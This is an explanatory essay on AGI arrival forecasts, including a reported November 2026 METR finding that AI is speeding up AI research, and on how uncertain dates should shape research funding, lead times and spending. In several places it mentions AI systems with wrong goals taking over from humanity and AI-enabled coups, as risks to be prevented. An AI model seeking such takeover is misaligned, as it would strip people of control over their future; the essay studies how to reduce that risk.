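# How AGI timeline forecasts affect investment, institutional reform and international strategy

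## What timeline forecasts say and how they have changed

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most economically valuable work at or above human level across many domains. Experts disagree about when it will arrive and, to some extent, about how to tell when it has. Researchers, companies and governments make forecasts of its arrival date, called timelines, which range from 2027 to well into the next century. Many plans that make sense for one end of that range would make little sense for the other.

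A science ministry with money for AI safety research can fund doctoral places or hire people who already work in the field. A doctorate takes about five years, and most graduates need a few more before they lead their own research. If AGI arrives in 2028, the students will still be writing their theses, and the ministry should have hired people who could start at once. If it arrives in 2045, the first students will be running laboratories and will have trained students of their own, growth that would be hard to buy later. The ministry has only forecasts to guide this choice, so it needs to know exactly what event they predict and how wide a range of dates they give.

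A timeline forecast is best expressed as a probability distribution over many years. Its median is the year by which the forecaster thinks AGI is 50% likely to have arrived, its mode is the most likely year of arrival, and its tail is the low probability spread over distant years. Because AGI could arrive very late but not earlier than now, the distribution is skewed toward later years and the mode falls before the median. *Broad Timelines*, an essay by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord that Forethought published earlier in 2026, reproduces a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher at the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely year for the arrival of AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would exist by then. His median was 2030, and he gave at least a 10%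 chance that it would arrive after 2050.

Quoting a single year hides the range of dates a forecaster considers plausible. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a detailed scenario in which AI goes from automating software work to superintelligence during 2027. That was their mode, or single most likely year, when they published. Their medians were later, and in November 2025 they added a note to clarify this because many news outlets had reported the scenario as a flat prediction.

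### Three different dates

Even a full probability distribution is of little use unless the reader knows which event it refers to. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, separates technical capability from deployment in working life, and both from the transformation of society. Suppose a laboratory builds a system that can do everything a tax accountant does. The capability now exists, but firms still have to buy the system, connect it to their records and satisfy their insurers, so it may be years before the system handles most accounts. This spread into everyday use is called diffusion. Large social changes, such as mass unemployment among office workers, may come later still.

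The three dates may not come in that order. A system that automates AI research could shift the balance of power between states before ordinary firms have bought any such system. Different institutions also need to plan for different dates. A security service worried about the theft of an advanced model has to be ready as soon as the model exists, while a labour ministry has until firms start to use it. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a survey of recent forecasts, adds a fourth date, the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change how things turn out.

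Ord forecasts when AI will become transformative, by which he means roughly the point when it could take over from humanity if its goals were wrong, has put half of all people permanently out of work, or has doubled the pace of technological progress. He uses this point because plans should pay off before it, since anything that matures later will probably be heavily disrupted. He also thinks the term "AGI" is becoming less useful as a marker now that AGI is near. An article in *Nature* in February 2026 argued that the best existing systems already qualify. Ord sets the bar a little higher but grants that the matter is debatable. Two people can therefore agree about what every system on the market can do but disagree about whether AGI is already here or a decade away.

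The wording of a survey question alone can move a forecast by decades. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a survey that Katja Grace and colleagues ran in 2023 and published in 2025, asked researchers from the leading AI conferences when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median answer was 2047. When the question was when all human labour would be fully automatable, the median was 2116.

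Much of the 69-year gap seems to reflect how unsettled respondents' opinions were. The main difference between the two questions was that one was about tasks and the other about occupations. Machines that can do every task can presumably do every occupation, so on a strict reading the two dates should be close together. Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap to deployment, which they take full automation to require, but this goes too far because Grace and colleagues told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, in both cases. Sarma and colleagues also note that a change of framing can shift answers by ten to fifteen years even within a single definition.

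The 2023 survey is now dated, because its respondents had seen none of the systems of 2025 and 2026. The medians had also shifted quickly before then. A year earlier, researchers' median answers to the same two questions were 2060 and 2164, so the 2023 medians were 13 and 48 years earlier. It was still the most recent large survey of experts when the RAND review came out in early 2026, but it is better evidence of how definitions affect forecasts than of when AGI will arrive.

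### From mid-century to the late 2020s

Around 2020, experts usually expected AGI near the middle of the century. On Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, the average expected wait for AGI was about fifty years, and it fell to about five years within the next five.

The meaning of "short" and "long" timelines has also changed. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, described the shift in an essay called *'Long' timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short*. According to Ord's Forethought essay, people with "short" timelines before ChatGPT appeared in 2022 typically meant ten to twenty years, and they argued for starting work immediately because preparation might take that long. People with "long" timelines saw no sign of AGI in the next thirty years, if it came this century at all, and thought work on controlling it was premature. By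 2025, a short timeline meant less than five years, and many firm believers in long timelines were talking of ten or twenty. A forecast of fifteen years would therefore have counted as short in 2018 and long in 2025.

Company leaders expected AGI sooner than nearly everyone else. By early 2025 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted it within five years, as Kokotajlo and colleagues noted at the time. Dario Amodei of Anthropic made the boldest forecast. He expected AI to be smarter than almost all humans at almost everything, most probably in 2026 or 2027.

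Several forecasts then moved later for some months. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had taken seriously the case for very fast progress in 2025, and *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) explained why the year had fallen short of it. The evidence came from METR, a research organisation that times how long skilled people take to do a set of software tasks, then finds the length of task that a model completes half of the time. That length had been doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and around 210 over the longer run. Despite the faster growth, models had not made the leap to eight-hour tasks by August, and much larger training runs had produced no sudden jump. At the end of the year, Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "automated coder" was late 2029. This is an AI so useful for coding that a leading company would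 sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared events with their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* and found that measured progress was running at about 65% of the pace they had described, a figure they later raised to about 75%.

Forecasts soon shortened again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder forward to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had become only slightly shorter since then, though they trusted their methods more. By October, Todd (2026) had concluded in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that hardly anyone except the company heads had expected as much progress as there had been in the previous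 eighteen months.

### The jump of November 2026

In the first week of November, METR published the results of an investigation inside Anthropic. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the findings; Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the project. Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the previous twelve months, as measured by an internal index that combines many test scores into one number. The investigators judged that AI's own contribution to the research was probably the main reason the faster pace was continuing.

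Cotra works out what a doubling in the pace of progress implies about how much AI speeds up researchers. Progress comes partly from more compute (the chips and processing power used to train and run models) and partly from better methods, which get more ability out of the same compute. AI assistants speed up only the work on methods. If methods had supplied half of the earlier growth, they would have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace; if they had supplied two thirds, two and a half times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times, which allows for doubt about how much of the speedup is due to AI.

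Better methods in turn need both researchers' labour and experiments, and experiments need chips. Cotra uses a standard economic formula, Cobb-Douglas, and assumes that labour and experimental compute matter about equally. With compute held fixed, output then grows only with the square root of labour, so getting two to three times the output requires labour to go four to nine times as fast. Easy ideas also run out sooner when a company finds them sooner, which raises the requirement further. Cotra's final, very rough estimate is that labour has to go ten times as fast. Anthropic's staff had informally reported a speedup of about twelvefold.

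If today's models multiply research labour by ten, the better models produced by that labour may multiply it further. This feedback loop moved the forecasts. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised the AI Futures Project's dates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, within days of METR's report. They put the acceleration due to AI alone at 1.7 times. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a figure that high by November.

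All of them now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development substantially. They define this roughly as AI good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Kokotajlo, the boldest of the group, previously gave even odds of reaching that point before 2029. They also see a 35% to 65% chance that, before 2028, AI will be able to outdo top experts at virtually all tasks, and so to automate all white-collar work. These forecasts are about when AI will be capable of the work, and do not imply that it will have replaced office workers by 2028.

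The group tried several methods. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gives July or September 2027. Extrapolating from the speedup reported by staff gives mid-2028. The group's full model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate, gives a median of February 2027. The agreement between methods adds only limited support for these dates, because most of the methods use data from a single company. METR's estimate is also uncertain, and the investigators would not have been surprised by a true figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3. The public version of the report omits most of the evidence they found most informative, including their reasons for attributing the continuing speed to AI.

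Other forecasters moved in the same direction, by different amounts. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026), a news report of 19 November, cited experts who think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027. According to Mowshowitz, the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030; his earlier median was 2032 for AI that learns any white-collar job as readily as a person does. The safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to twelve months. Mowshowitz himself gives a somewhat under 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, would be surprised to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028, and worries that some people now treat a possibility as the baseline. *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* (Linch, 2026) argues that the date does not depend entirely on the loop, because extrapolation reaches superhuman AI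 as early as 2028 or 2029 even if the doubling was a single jump and the pace rises no further.

At the start of the year, crowd forecasts were later than this. Sarma and colleagues found that the central estimates from prediction markets, and from models that extrapolate from compute, fell in the 2030s. Those estimates predate METR's report, so they are not a reliable guide to what the same crowds would forecast now.

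### The case for longer and broader timelines

A shortage of chips is the usual reason for doubting the fastest dates. O’Shei (2026) argues in a short blog post, *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, that faster engineers can write scripts and prepare tests in hours instead of days, but still have to wait for machines, power and clean data to find out whether an idea works. Cotra's arithmetic already includes part of this objection, because the shortage of experimental compute reduces a tenfold gain in labour to a doubling of progress. In Cotra's formula, extra labour always helps, though by less and less. If experiments are a harder limit than the formula allows, the loop stalls and the recent doubling is most of the possible gain. A year of data from one company is not enough to tell which is right.

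Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, has defended one of the longest prominent forecasts, with a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. In a 2025 essay, *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil argued that present systems still lack many of the abilities a remote worker needs, that developing them will take much more compute, and that research alone cannot produce runaway progress because it also depends on compute. The forecast predates the evidence of late 2026, and Erdil's estimates had already been moving earlier since 2023. Even so, it covers only work done at a computer, and a forecast for all labour, including physical labour, could be later without contradicting anything in METR's report.

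Ord, who sides with neither camp, puts his median for transformative AI at 2038, with an 80% interval that runs from three years to a hundred. He thinks everyone's probability distribution should have roughly that shape, for two reasons. Well-informed people from several fields have studied the question for years and still disagree, so giving a narrow range amounts to claiming to see further than nearly all of them. Experts' own ranges are also wide when they give them. All the leading estimates that Epoch AI collected in 2023 had 80% intervals at least fifty years across. Part of the public disagreement may therefore be a matter of emphasis. One side says that the world could change within a few years and the other says that ten or twenty years is likelier, but both statements can be true under a single probability distribution.

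Ord also argues that wide uncertainty among experts does not entitle a minister to pick whichever date suits. Ord compares this to a mayor who learns that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it will not. Waiting for the experts to agree is no better, because they will probably agree only once events are under way.

The argument from disagreement is weaker when forecasters have not all seen the same evidence. Ord wrote before METR's report, when he gave transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving within five years. Someone who finds the report convincing should raise that figure, perhaps by a lot. It is less obvious that the latest dates in the range should also move earlier. The AI Futures Project's dates assume that nobody deliberately slows development, while Ord mentions a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which would cut off the West's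 largest source of chips. A forecast that allows for politics and war has to cover a wider range of dates than one that excludes them, even if both rest on the same view of the technology.

### Where to divide the future

When median expert forecasts for AGI were near 2050, planners lost little by considering only two cases, AGI within two decades and AGI much later. Twenty years was roughly long enough to found a research field, train its people and build institutions around them. Planners therefore had reason to start at once if they expected AGI within that period, and to wait and learn more if they expected it much later. The twenty-year cutoff also matched how people talked at the time, since the shortest timelines in common use were the ten to twenty years that Toner describes.

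The old dividing line no longer separates forecasts very much, because most of the dates forecasters now argue about fall before it. Kokotajlo's forecast from earlier in 2026 placed 76% of the probability within the current US presidential term and the next two, which end in January 2037. Ord's timelines are a good deal longer, but he still put half of the probability no later than 2038.

The years on that side also differ greatly. If transformative AI comes in 2028, Ord expects technologies and leading companies to be much the same as today, and the American president probably will be too. By 2035, export controls may have pushed China into building a strong chip industry, a burst bubble may have eliminated today's leading firms, and high unemployment may have changed what regulation voters will accept. Later dates also leave more time to prepare. Ord reckons that a book needs about five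 years from first plan to real influence. The ministry's doctoral students would graduate in about 2031, so a cutoff at 2046 doesn't help in deciding whether to fund them.

Many planners divide AGI timelines into short (arrival within about five years), medium (five to twenty years) and long (more than twenty years). The boundaries are rough, but the five-year one falls near the point where a government no longer has time to create new agencies and train new specialists, and has to manage with those it already has.

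## How a spread of dates changes what to do now

A science ministry deciding whether to fund doctoral places can use a forecast spread over many years to find the chance that the graduates will be ready in time and the chance that they will be too late only because the ministry delayed its decision. It needs both probabilities to decide, but it does not need to know the year in which AGI will arrive.

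Let *L* be the programme's lead time, the years between deciding on a measure and its taking effect. The programme costs *C*. It is worth *V* if it is ready before AGI arrives, *T* years from now, and nothing if it is not. Starting now is then worth

*V* × P(*T* > *L*) − *C*

where P(*T* > *L*) is the probability that AGI takes longer to arrive than the programme takes to work. The programme is worth starting if that probability is greater than *C* divided by *V*. A measure worth ten times its cost therefore deserves a start even if it has only a one in eight chance of being ready.

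In the Forethought essay, Ord applies the same reasoning to writing books. With a five-year lead time and a one in five chance that transformative AI comes sooner, a new book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He had earlier ruled out another book because AGI seemed too close, and now thinks he gave that argument too much weight. If someone puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at 50%, the book keeps half its value, which may still be enough to justify writing it if their second-best project is much worse.

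Now suppose the ministry waits *d* years before it starts. If AGI arrives before *L*, the programme would have been too late anyway. If AGI arrives after *L* + *d*, the programme is in time despite the wait. The delay is fatal only when AGI arrives between the two, so waiting loses

*V* × P(*L* < *T* ≤ *L* + *d*)

In return for waiting, the ministry avoids paying for the programme if AGI arrives in the meantime, and it may learn something that changes its mind. The second benefit is called option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known.

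### A worked example

The numbers here are illustrative, not a forecast. In this example, the programme takes five years, and the ministry would like to wait three years for its next spending review. AGI has a constant hazard rate, meaning that if it has not yet arrived, its chance of arriving in the next year is always the same. That chance is about 13% if the median arrival time is five years and a little over 3% if it is twenty. The chance that AGI is still absent after *t* years is one half raised to the power of *t* divided by the median.

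| Median arrival | Ready in time if started now | Ready in time after a three-year wait | Chance that the delay is fatal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 years | 10% | 2% | 7% |
| 5 years | 50% | 33% | 17% |
| 10 years | 71% | 57% | 13% |
| 20 years | 84% | 76% | 8% |
| 50 years | 93% | 90% | 4% |

(The last column is worked out before rounding.)

Slow measures are most urgent when the median forecast for AGI is neither very short nor very long, and the slower the measure, the longer the median at which delay does the most damage. For a five-year programme and a three-year wait, that median is 4.4 years. For a fifteen-year programme and the same wait, it is about eleven years. If the median is a year and a half, the five-year programme would come too late nine times in ten even if the ministry started at once, so waiting would do little further harm. If the median is fifty years, waiting would also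 do little harm, because AGI is unlikely to arrive in any particular three-year period.

A ministry that expects AGI very soon still has to decide quickly. If its median forecast is a year and a half away, waiting removes three quarters of the programme's already small chance of success. The ministry should either start the programme at once or replace it with something faster, and it should replace it unless the programme is worth at least ten times its cost.

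Option value can reverse the choice. Suppose the ministry isn't sure that the programme will teach the right skills. The programme costs 20 and is equally likely to be worth 200 or nothing, so its average value is 100. Watching a similar programme abroad for three years would show which value is right, and the ministry would then pay only if the programme was worth 200. At a median of five years, starting now is worth 30 and waiting is worth about 26. At a median of twenty, starting now is worth 64 and waiting is worth 67. The ministry should therefore start now under the first forecast and wait under the second. The differences are small, so the ministry would not lose much here by picking the wrong forecast.

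The calculation assumes that the ministry learns something useful before it has to act. It can expect to learn how good a programme is by watching one, but it has less reason to expect to learn the date of AGI in time. Waiting for a better forecast therefore has much less option value than waiting for a better programme.

### Rising hazard, rushed work and steps that cannot be undone

A constant hazard rate suits some dangers better than others. As *Timing of existential risk mitigation* points out, the risk of an asteroid strike is spread roughly evenly over time, while most of the harm from climate change would come late. AGI depends on progress that accumulates, so its hazard rate may well rise. If the rate starts at zero and rises linearly, with the same five medians as before, the chance that a three-year delay is fatal is close to zero at a median of a year and a half, 33% at five years,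 20% at ten, 6% at twenty and 1% at fifty. Arrival dates now cluster around the median, so a delay does great harm if it spans the cluster and almost none if it falls well outside it.

Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026, which Ord breaks down by American presidential terms in the Forethought essay, gave a 28% chance that AGI would arrive before January 2029, 35% for the next term, 13% for the term after that and 24% for everything later. The hazard rate, which is the yearly chance of arrival if AGI has not already arrived, is therefore roughly 11% in the first period, 15% in the second and 10% in the third. The fall makes sense because a world still without AGI in 2033 has probably run into some obstacle that is hard to see today. Leaving a measure to the next administration instead of starting it now would lose 35% of its value if the delay moved its completion from January 2029 to January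 2033. Kokotajlo's dates have since moved earlier, which makes the January 2029 deadline harder to meet.

The ministry may also be able to pay for a faster programme. Retraining experienced engineers instead of teaching students from the beginning could cut the lead time from five years to three. With a constant hazard rate, the faster route adds about 15% of *V* at a median of a year and a half, 16% at five years, 11% at ten and 3% at fifty. At the shortest median, the speed-up is worth more than the entire slow programme, which had only a 10% chance of being ready in time. Being able to speed up later also makes waiting safer. If the ministry can wait three years and then finish in three, the delay matters only if AGI arrives during the sixth year. At a median of five years, that cuts the chance that waiting makes the programme too late from 17% to under 7%.

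More money can't always speed up work, partly because some work has to go through a long series of stages, as a builder has to finish one storey of a skyscraper before starting the next. Ord (2014) calls this serial depth in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*. Research that builds on earlier research can be like this. However, Ord was least certain of this factor and noted that examples from business seem to involve a couple of years at most.

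Some measures cannot be undone. A ministry can stop admitting students to a programme that turns out badly, but nobody can recall a model's parameters once a company has published them. Taking an irreversible step now is justified only if the loss from waiting exceeds the value of what might be learned in the meantime, including that the step was a mistake. Waiting is irreversible too, because later spending cannot recover the lost years. It often helps to split a measure in two. The ministry can recruit supervisors and design the courses now, which is slow but costs little, and commit larger sums when it knows more.

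### Multiplying probability by leverage

So far *V* has been the same whenever AGI arrives, but in practice the same effort may achieve much more on one timeline than on another. Leverage is how much an effort would change the outcome if a particular timeline is correct, and the effort should go where probability multiplied by leverage is highest. If AGI has a 20% chance of arriving within five years, and a research grant would do five times as much good in that case as in the other 80%, the grant should go to work aimed at the earlier arrival, because 0.2 × 5 is greater than 0.8 × 1.

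There are good arguments that early work has more leverage, and also that later work does. In the 2014 essay, Ord mostly gives reasons to leave direct work for later. He says people are nearsighted about time, so a researcher who works on a distant danger may choose the wrong danger or approach, or solve something that others would have solved anyway. He thought it plausible that specific research would be worth less than a tenth as much if done early rather than later. But work that builds capacity, such as training people, raising money, winning supporters and correcting the direction of a whole field, is worth more the earlier it happens, because its benefits last or compound. An hour spent building a movement early might produce a hundred hours of work later, and Ord thought that labour spent on growth or a better direction could plausibly be ten times as valuable as it would be otherwise.

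Ord offered these figures as orders of magnitude, without equations behind them. They also relied on the forecasts of the time. In a survey, 174 experts had given even odds of roughly human-level AI by 2040, and the leading researchers among them had said 2050, which left 25 to 35 years for growth. He still allowed for some early research, because a field with no results would struggle to attract money, academics or supporters.

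The argument weakens when the date is uncertain, as Owen Cotton-Barratt pointed out in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015), because only people working now can do anything about a danger that comes early, while many others will have a chance to work on one that comes late. His model has two cases, in which AI arrives either "soon", within twenty years, or "later", in the fifty years after that.

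The model assumes that nobody knows how hard the safety problem is. If it could need anywhere from a hundred researcher-years to a hundred thousand, each doubling of the total effort adds roughly the same chance of success. The value of one more year of work is then inversely proportional to all the work people will have done by the deadline, so the tenth researcher matters a hundred times as much as the thousandth. The value of work on the soon case relative to the later case is the product of three ratios: how likely the soon case is compared with the later one, how well people can foresee what will be useful in the soon case compared with the later one, and how much total effort the later case will receive compared with the soon one.

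Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute estimated the ratios, with medians of 0.22 for probability, 1.5 for foresight and 10 for total effort, which multiply to 3.3. By these estimates, extra direct work on the soon case was about three times as valuable as on the later case, even though the soon case was less than a quarter as likely.

In a second model, which included only growth, present work attracts future work, so adding 1% to the effort to date leaves the total 1% higher from then on. Under the same rule about doublings, that 1% is worth the same whenever the deadline falls, so only the probability of each case and the work already done on it matter. The earlier case was 0.22 times as likely as the later one, but the later problem had already received three times as much work. Work on the earlier case was therefore worth 0.66 (0.22 × 3) times as much, which makes work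 on the later case about 1.5 times as valuable.

Cotton-Barratt built the two models to err in opposite directions and thought the truth lay between them. They drew on eight estimates of the probability ratio and five of each of the other ratios, and the estimates for total effort ranged from 1.4 to 30. The first model gives about 0.1 with the lowest estimate of every ratio and about 150 with the highest. Cotton-Barratt concluded that neither case beats the other by several orders of magnitude, so a very good opportunity in one is often better than an ordinary opportunity in the other. This result is modest, but it rules out ignoring either case.

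The first model's structure still holds, although its twenty-year dividing line is out of date. Ord's 2026 forecast makes AGI a quarter as likely to arrive within five years as after that, which is almost the same ratio the Oxford researchers used in 2015 for a twenty-year line. The model may therefore give much the same results for a five-year line today as it did for a twenty-year line then, provided that its other two ratios have not changed much. Nobody has collected new estimates of those two ratios.

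### Arrival in 2027, 2035 and 2045

Both models count only the chance of avoiding a catastrophe. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (January 2026), a Forethought research note by Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill, also considers how good the future would be if people did avoid one. Preventing an AI takeover achieves less if the world that survives is a dictatorship. The note compares three dates for the full automation of AI research: the end of 2027 (short), 2035 (medium) and 2045 (long).

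The note separates two ways of helping. One is to lower the risk of AI takeover, which is worth the reduction in risk multiplied by the value of the future without a takeover. The other is to improve that future, for instance by making it harder to stage a coup with AI. This work is worth the improvement multiplied by the chance that there is no takeover.

Taylor and MacAskill each estimated the value of a future without takeover for all three dates. They assumed that nearly all the value lies in futures close to the best possible, and that reaching one requires four things to go right. Each probability below is conditional on the things listed above it having gone right, and Taylor's figure comes first.

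| What has to go right | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No group of fewer than twenty people controls almost everything | 76%, 80% | 80%, 87% | 75%, 80% |
| No other catastrophe, such as a great war or an engineered pandemic | 97%, 99% | 96%, 97% | 95%, 96% |
| Enough people with good enough values hold power | 57%, 16% | 65%, 20% | 55%, 14% |
| They reflect well and strike good bargains with others | 50%, 35% | 55%, 42% | 40%, 40% |
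| Resulting value, where 1 is the best achievable future | 0.21, 0.044 | 0.27, 0.068 | 0.14, 0.043 |

On these figures, the future is worth about 30% to 50% more if research is automated in 2035 than if it happens in 2027, and about 55% to 90% more than if it happens in 2045. The biggest reason for the lower value in 2027 is the risk of concentrated power. If AI improves very fast in an unprepared world, a few people in one company or government could seize control. Taylor put the risk of a coup in a dominant United States at 22% for 2027 and 10% for 2035. For 2045, the biggest reason is the greater chance that China leads. Taylor gave China a 10% chance of a decisive lead over all other countries if research is automated in 2027 and a 50% chance if it happens in 2045, and both authors thought an extreme concentration of power was about 50% likely if China led.

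These estimates are fragile, and Forethought presents them as a rough note for discussion. The note describes many of the numbers as guesses whose reasoning can't be fully spelled out. Before the exercise, Forethought expected later dates to look better, and it says that repeating the exercise on another day could have put 2027 on top. The arithmetic also seems to contain an error. Taylor's four probabilities for 2045 multiply to nearly 0.16, not 0.14, which would reduce her gap between 2035 and 2045 from 93% to about 75%. This does not change the ranking, but the ranking depends heavily on the view that the future is worth much less under Chinese leadership than under American leadership. Anyone who doubts that, or who expects power to become about as concentrated in the United States, would have much less reason to prefer 2035 to 2045.

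The advice depends on who receives it. A researcher who could cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case would have more leverage in the 2027 case only if they could cut it there by more than about 1.3 points on Taylor's figures, or 1.5 on MacAskill's. According to the note, experienced researchers and policymakers plausibly meet this condition, because they can begin at once and few others will have time to join them. In the lead-time formula, their *L* is close to zero.

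The note advises funders, by contrast, to aim nearer to 2035. If AGI comes very soon, the shortage will be of people, not money, and it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well without time to train staff. A later date gives new organisations time to grow. It probably also means slower progress around the critical point, and so a longer period in which money could buy the labour of AI systems that people still control. For those trying to improve the future rather than prevent takeover, the note tentatively suggests aiming at 2045, when the chance of having avoided takeover is higher.

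Growth explains much of the difference. The note suggests that the resources of the effective altruism movement, which funds much of this work, have grown by 10% to 25% a year. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, the version posted on the movement's forum, bases this range on estimates that membership grew by 10% to 20% a year in the late 2010s and that committed money, excluding funds linked to the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, grew by 24% a year. From 2027 to 2035, resources would double at 10% a year and grow sixfold at 25%. But if AGI arrived later, governments and other donors would also have become involved, so each unit of resources would probably achieve less.

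Leverage has to be multiplied by the probability of each date, which the note deliberately leaves out. METR's findings in November raised the probability of the earliest date, but little more than a year remained before it. The findings therefore strengthen the case for work that can start immediately, but not for a programme that needs five years.

### One forecast, many roles

It is more practical for people to specialise in part of the range of dates than for each person to plan around every date, weighted by its probability and leverage. Delaney suggests in *What timelines to act on* that staff at leading AI developers and in key government posts should concentrate on very early dates and secondary-school pupils on later ones, even if they all believe the same forecast. People would then take the part of the range that suits their position, and the forecast would determine how many people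 and how much money go to each part.

In the Forethought essay, Ord urges governments, civil society and academics to hedge more against AGI arriving early by giving that possibility somewhat more attention than its probability alone would justify. Specialists in AI safety already do this, and he suspects that some have gone too far and are betting on early arrival. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be the best about half the time after they account for the chance that AGI comes first.

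One commenter on Forethought's essay disagrees, putting the chance that AI research will be fully automated within five years at 50% and arguing that most people should aim at early dates. The commenter argues that early cases are riskier and easier to plan for, and that work done for them usually remains useful if AGI comes late, while work done for late dates is less useful if AGI comes early. If that is right, people lose little by aiming early. A reader on the discussion site LessWrong, where the essay also appeared, objected that short timelines can also justify harmful work, such as a company building more powerful AI because AGI is coming anyway and had better come from people who care about safety. The claim that early work remains useful is convincing for training researchers or testing models. It is much less convincing for work that itself brings AGI closer, since a mistake there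 cannot be reversed if the forecast was wrong.

### How fast to spend

A funder with a fixed sum faces the lead-time problem every year. Spending the money now produces research sooner, while saving it earns interest and pays for more research later, if AGI has not arrived by then. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) is the most detailed attempt to solve this problem.

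Their model has one funder, who divides each year's spending between research and influence over the companies that build AI. The money *M* grows at an interest rate *r* and shrinks with spending on each, so that its yearly change is

*rM* − *x*<sub>research</sub> − *x*<sub>influence</sub>

Spending adds to a stock of research and a stock of influence, with diminishing returns. On the central assumptions, doubling a year's research budget increases the research added that year by only 23%. Both stocks decay, and influence loses half its value in under three years as companies rise and fall. Together they make up preparedness. The chance that AGI goes well follows an S-shaped curve as preparedness rises, almost flat when preparedness is very low, steep in the middle and flat again near the top. The computer then searches for the spending schedule that gives the highest chance of success, averaged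 over all possible arrival dates, weighted by their probability, and discounted by 2% a year for other disasters.

The best average rates of spending for the years 2022 to 2030, as a share of the funder's capital, were roughly as follows.

| How hard it is to make AGI safe | Median AGI in 2030 | Median AGI in 2040 | Median AGI in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% a year | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
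| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% to 6.5% |

Funders concerned with AI risk were then spending an estimated 3% a year at most. At medium difficulty, the best schedule gave a 39% higher discounted chance of success than spending a steady 4% if the median was 2030, and a 12% higher chance if it was 2050. The date affects the best spending rate most when safety is hard, because of the S-shaped curve. A funder with decades to go gains little from spending early, while preparedness is on the flat lower part of the curve, and does better to let the money grow until it can pay for the steep part, but a funder with eight years doesn't have time to wait.

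Cook and Corlouer also tested the effect of a "fire alarm", a period before AGI in which everyone knows it is about to arrive. A six-month warning in which the funder could spend a tenth of the remaining money raised the measure of success by 36%, and a year's warning with a fifth of the money raised it by 56%. The warning also increased the best rate of early spending, though one might expect it to justify saving more for the last moment.

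The direction of the model's results deserves more trust than the percentages. The model has about forty inputs, which Cook estimated after thinking about each for at least five minutes, "sometimes no more". It leaves out most research that other people would do anyway, which its authors consider its biggest weakness, especially for late dates. It also assumes that spending does not affect when AGI arrives and that savings grow smoothly. More than half of the wealth used to estimate the starting money belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose exchange FTX collapsed the month after the model came out. In the model, halving the starting money lowers the measure of success by about 31%.

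*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* uses a simpler model and gets much lower rates. In it, a single funder decides once a decade how much to spend, without knowing how much research will be enough. With a median of ten years, the best rate is 5% a year for the first decade and 1% to 2% after that if AGI has still not arrived. With a median around 2050, spending peaks at about 3% a year. With a median a hundred years away, the funder spends nothing for fifty years and then about 1% a year. Part of the gap between 5% and 35% comes from what each model assumes about money left over when AGI arrives. The simpler model counts it as valuable if everyone survives to spend it, while Cook and Corlouer's model gives it no value. An earlier draft of the simpler model also gave it no value, and recommended spending a much larger share each decade. So the right pace depends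 partly on whether money would still be useful after AGI, and not only on when AGI arrives. In both models, a nearer median calls for faster spending.

If the date matters this much, better forecasts should be worth paying for. *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022) uses the same model to estimate their value to a funder who is unsure whether the median is 2027 or 2039. Moving from near certainty in the wrong median to near certainty in the right one, and changing the spending to match, raises the measure of success by 20% to 40%. The worst mistake is to be very confident of an early date when the date is late and safety is hard, because the funder then spends money that should have stayed invested. Changes of less than ten percentage points in the funder's confidence make almost no difference, and neither does moving from 40% to 60%. Cook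 thought funders should spend faster whichever date they believed, because they were spending much less at the time than even the later median called for.

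## Investing in chips, data centres and power when the date is uncertain

A company that builds AI data centres has to bet on the date of AGI, as a research funder does, but what it buys loses value while it waits. A chip bought in 2026 may be worth very little by 2031, though the building around it and the power line that feeds it could last into the 2050s. All of them may earn a great deal if AGI arrives in 2028. If it arrives in 2040, the chips will have been scrapped long before, but the power line will probably still be in use.

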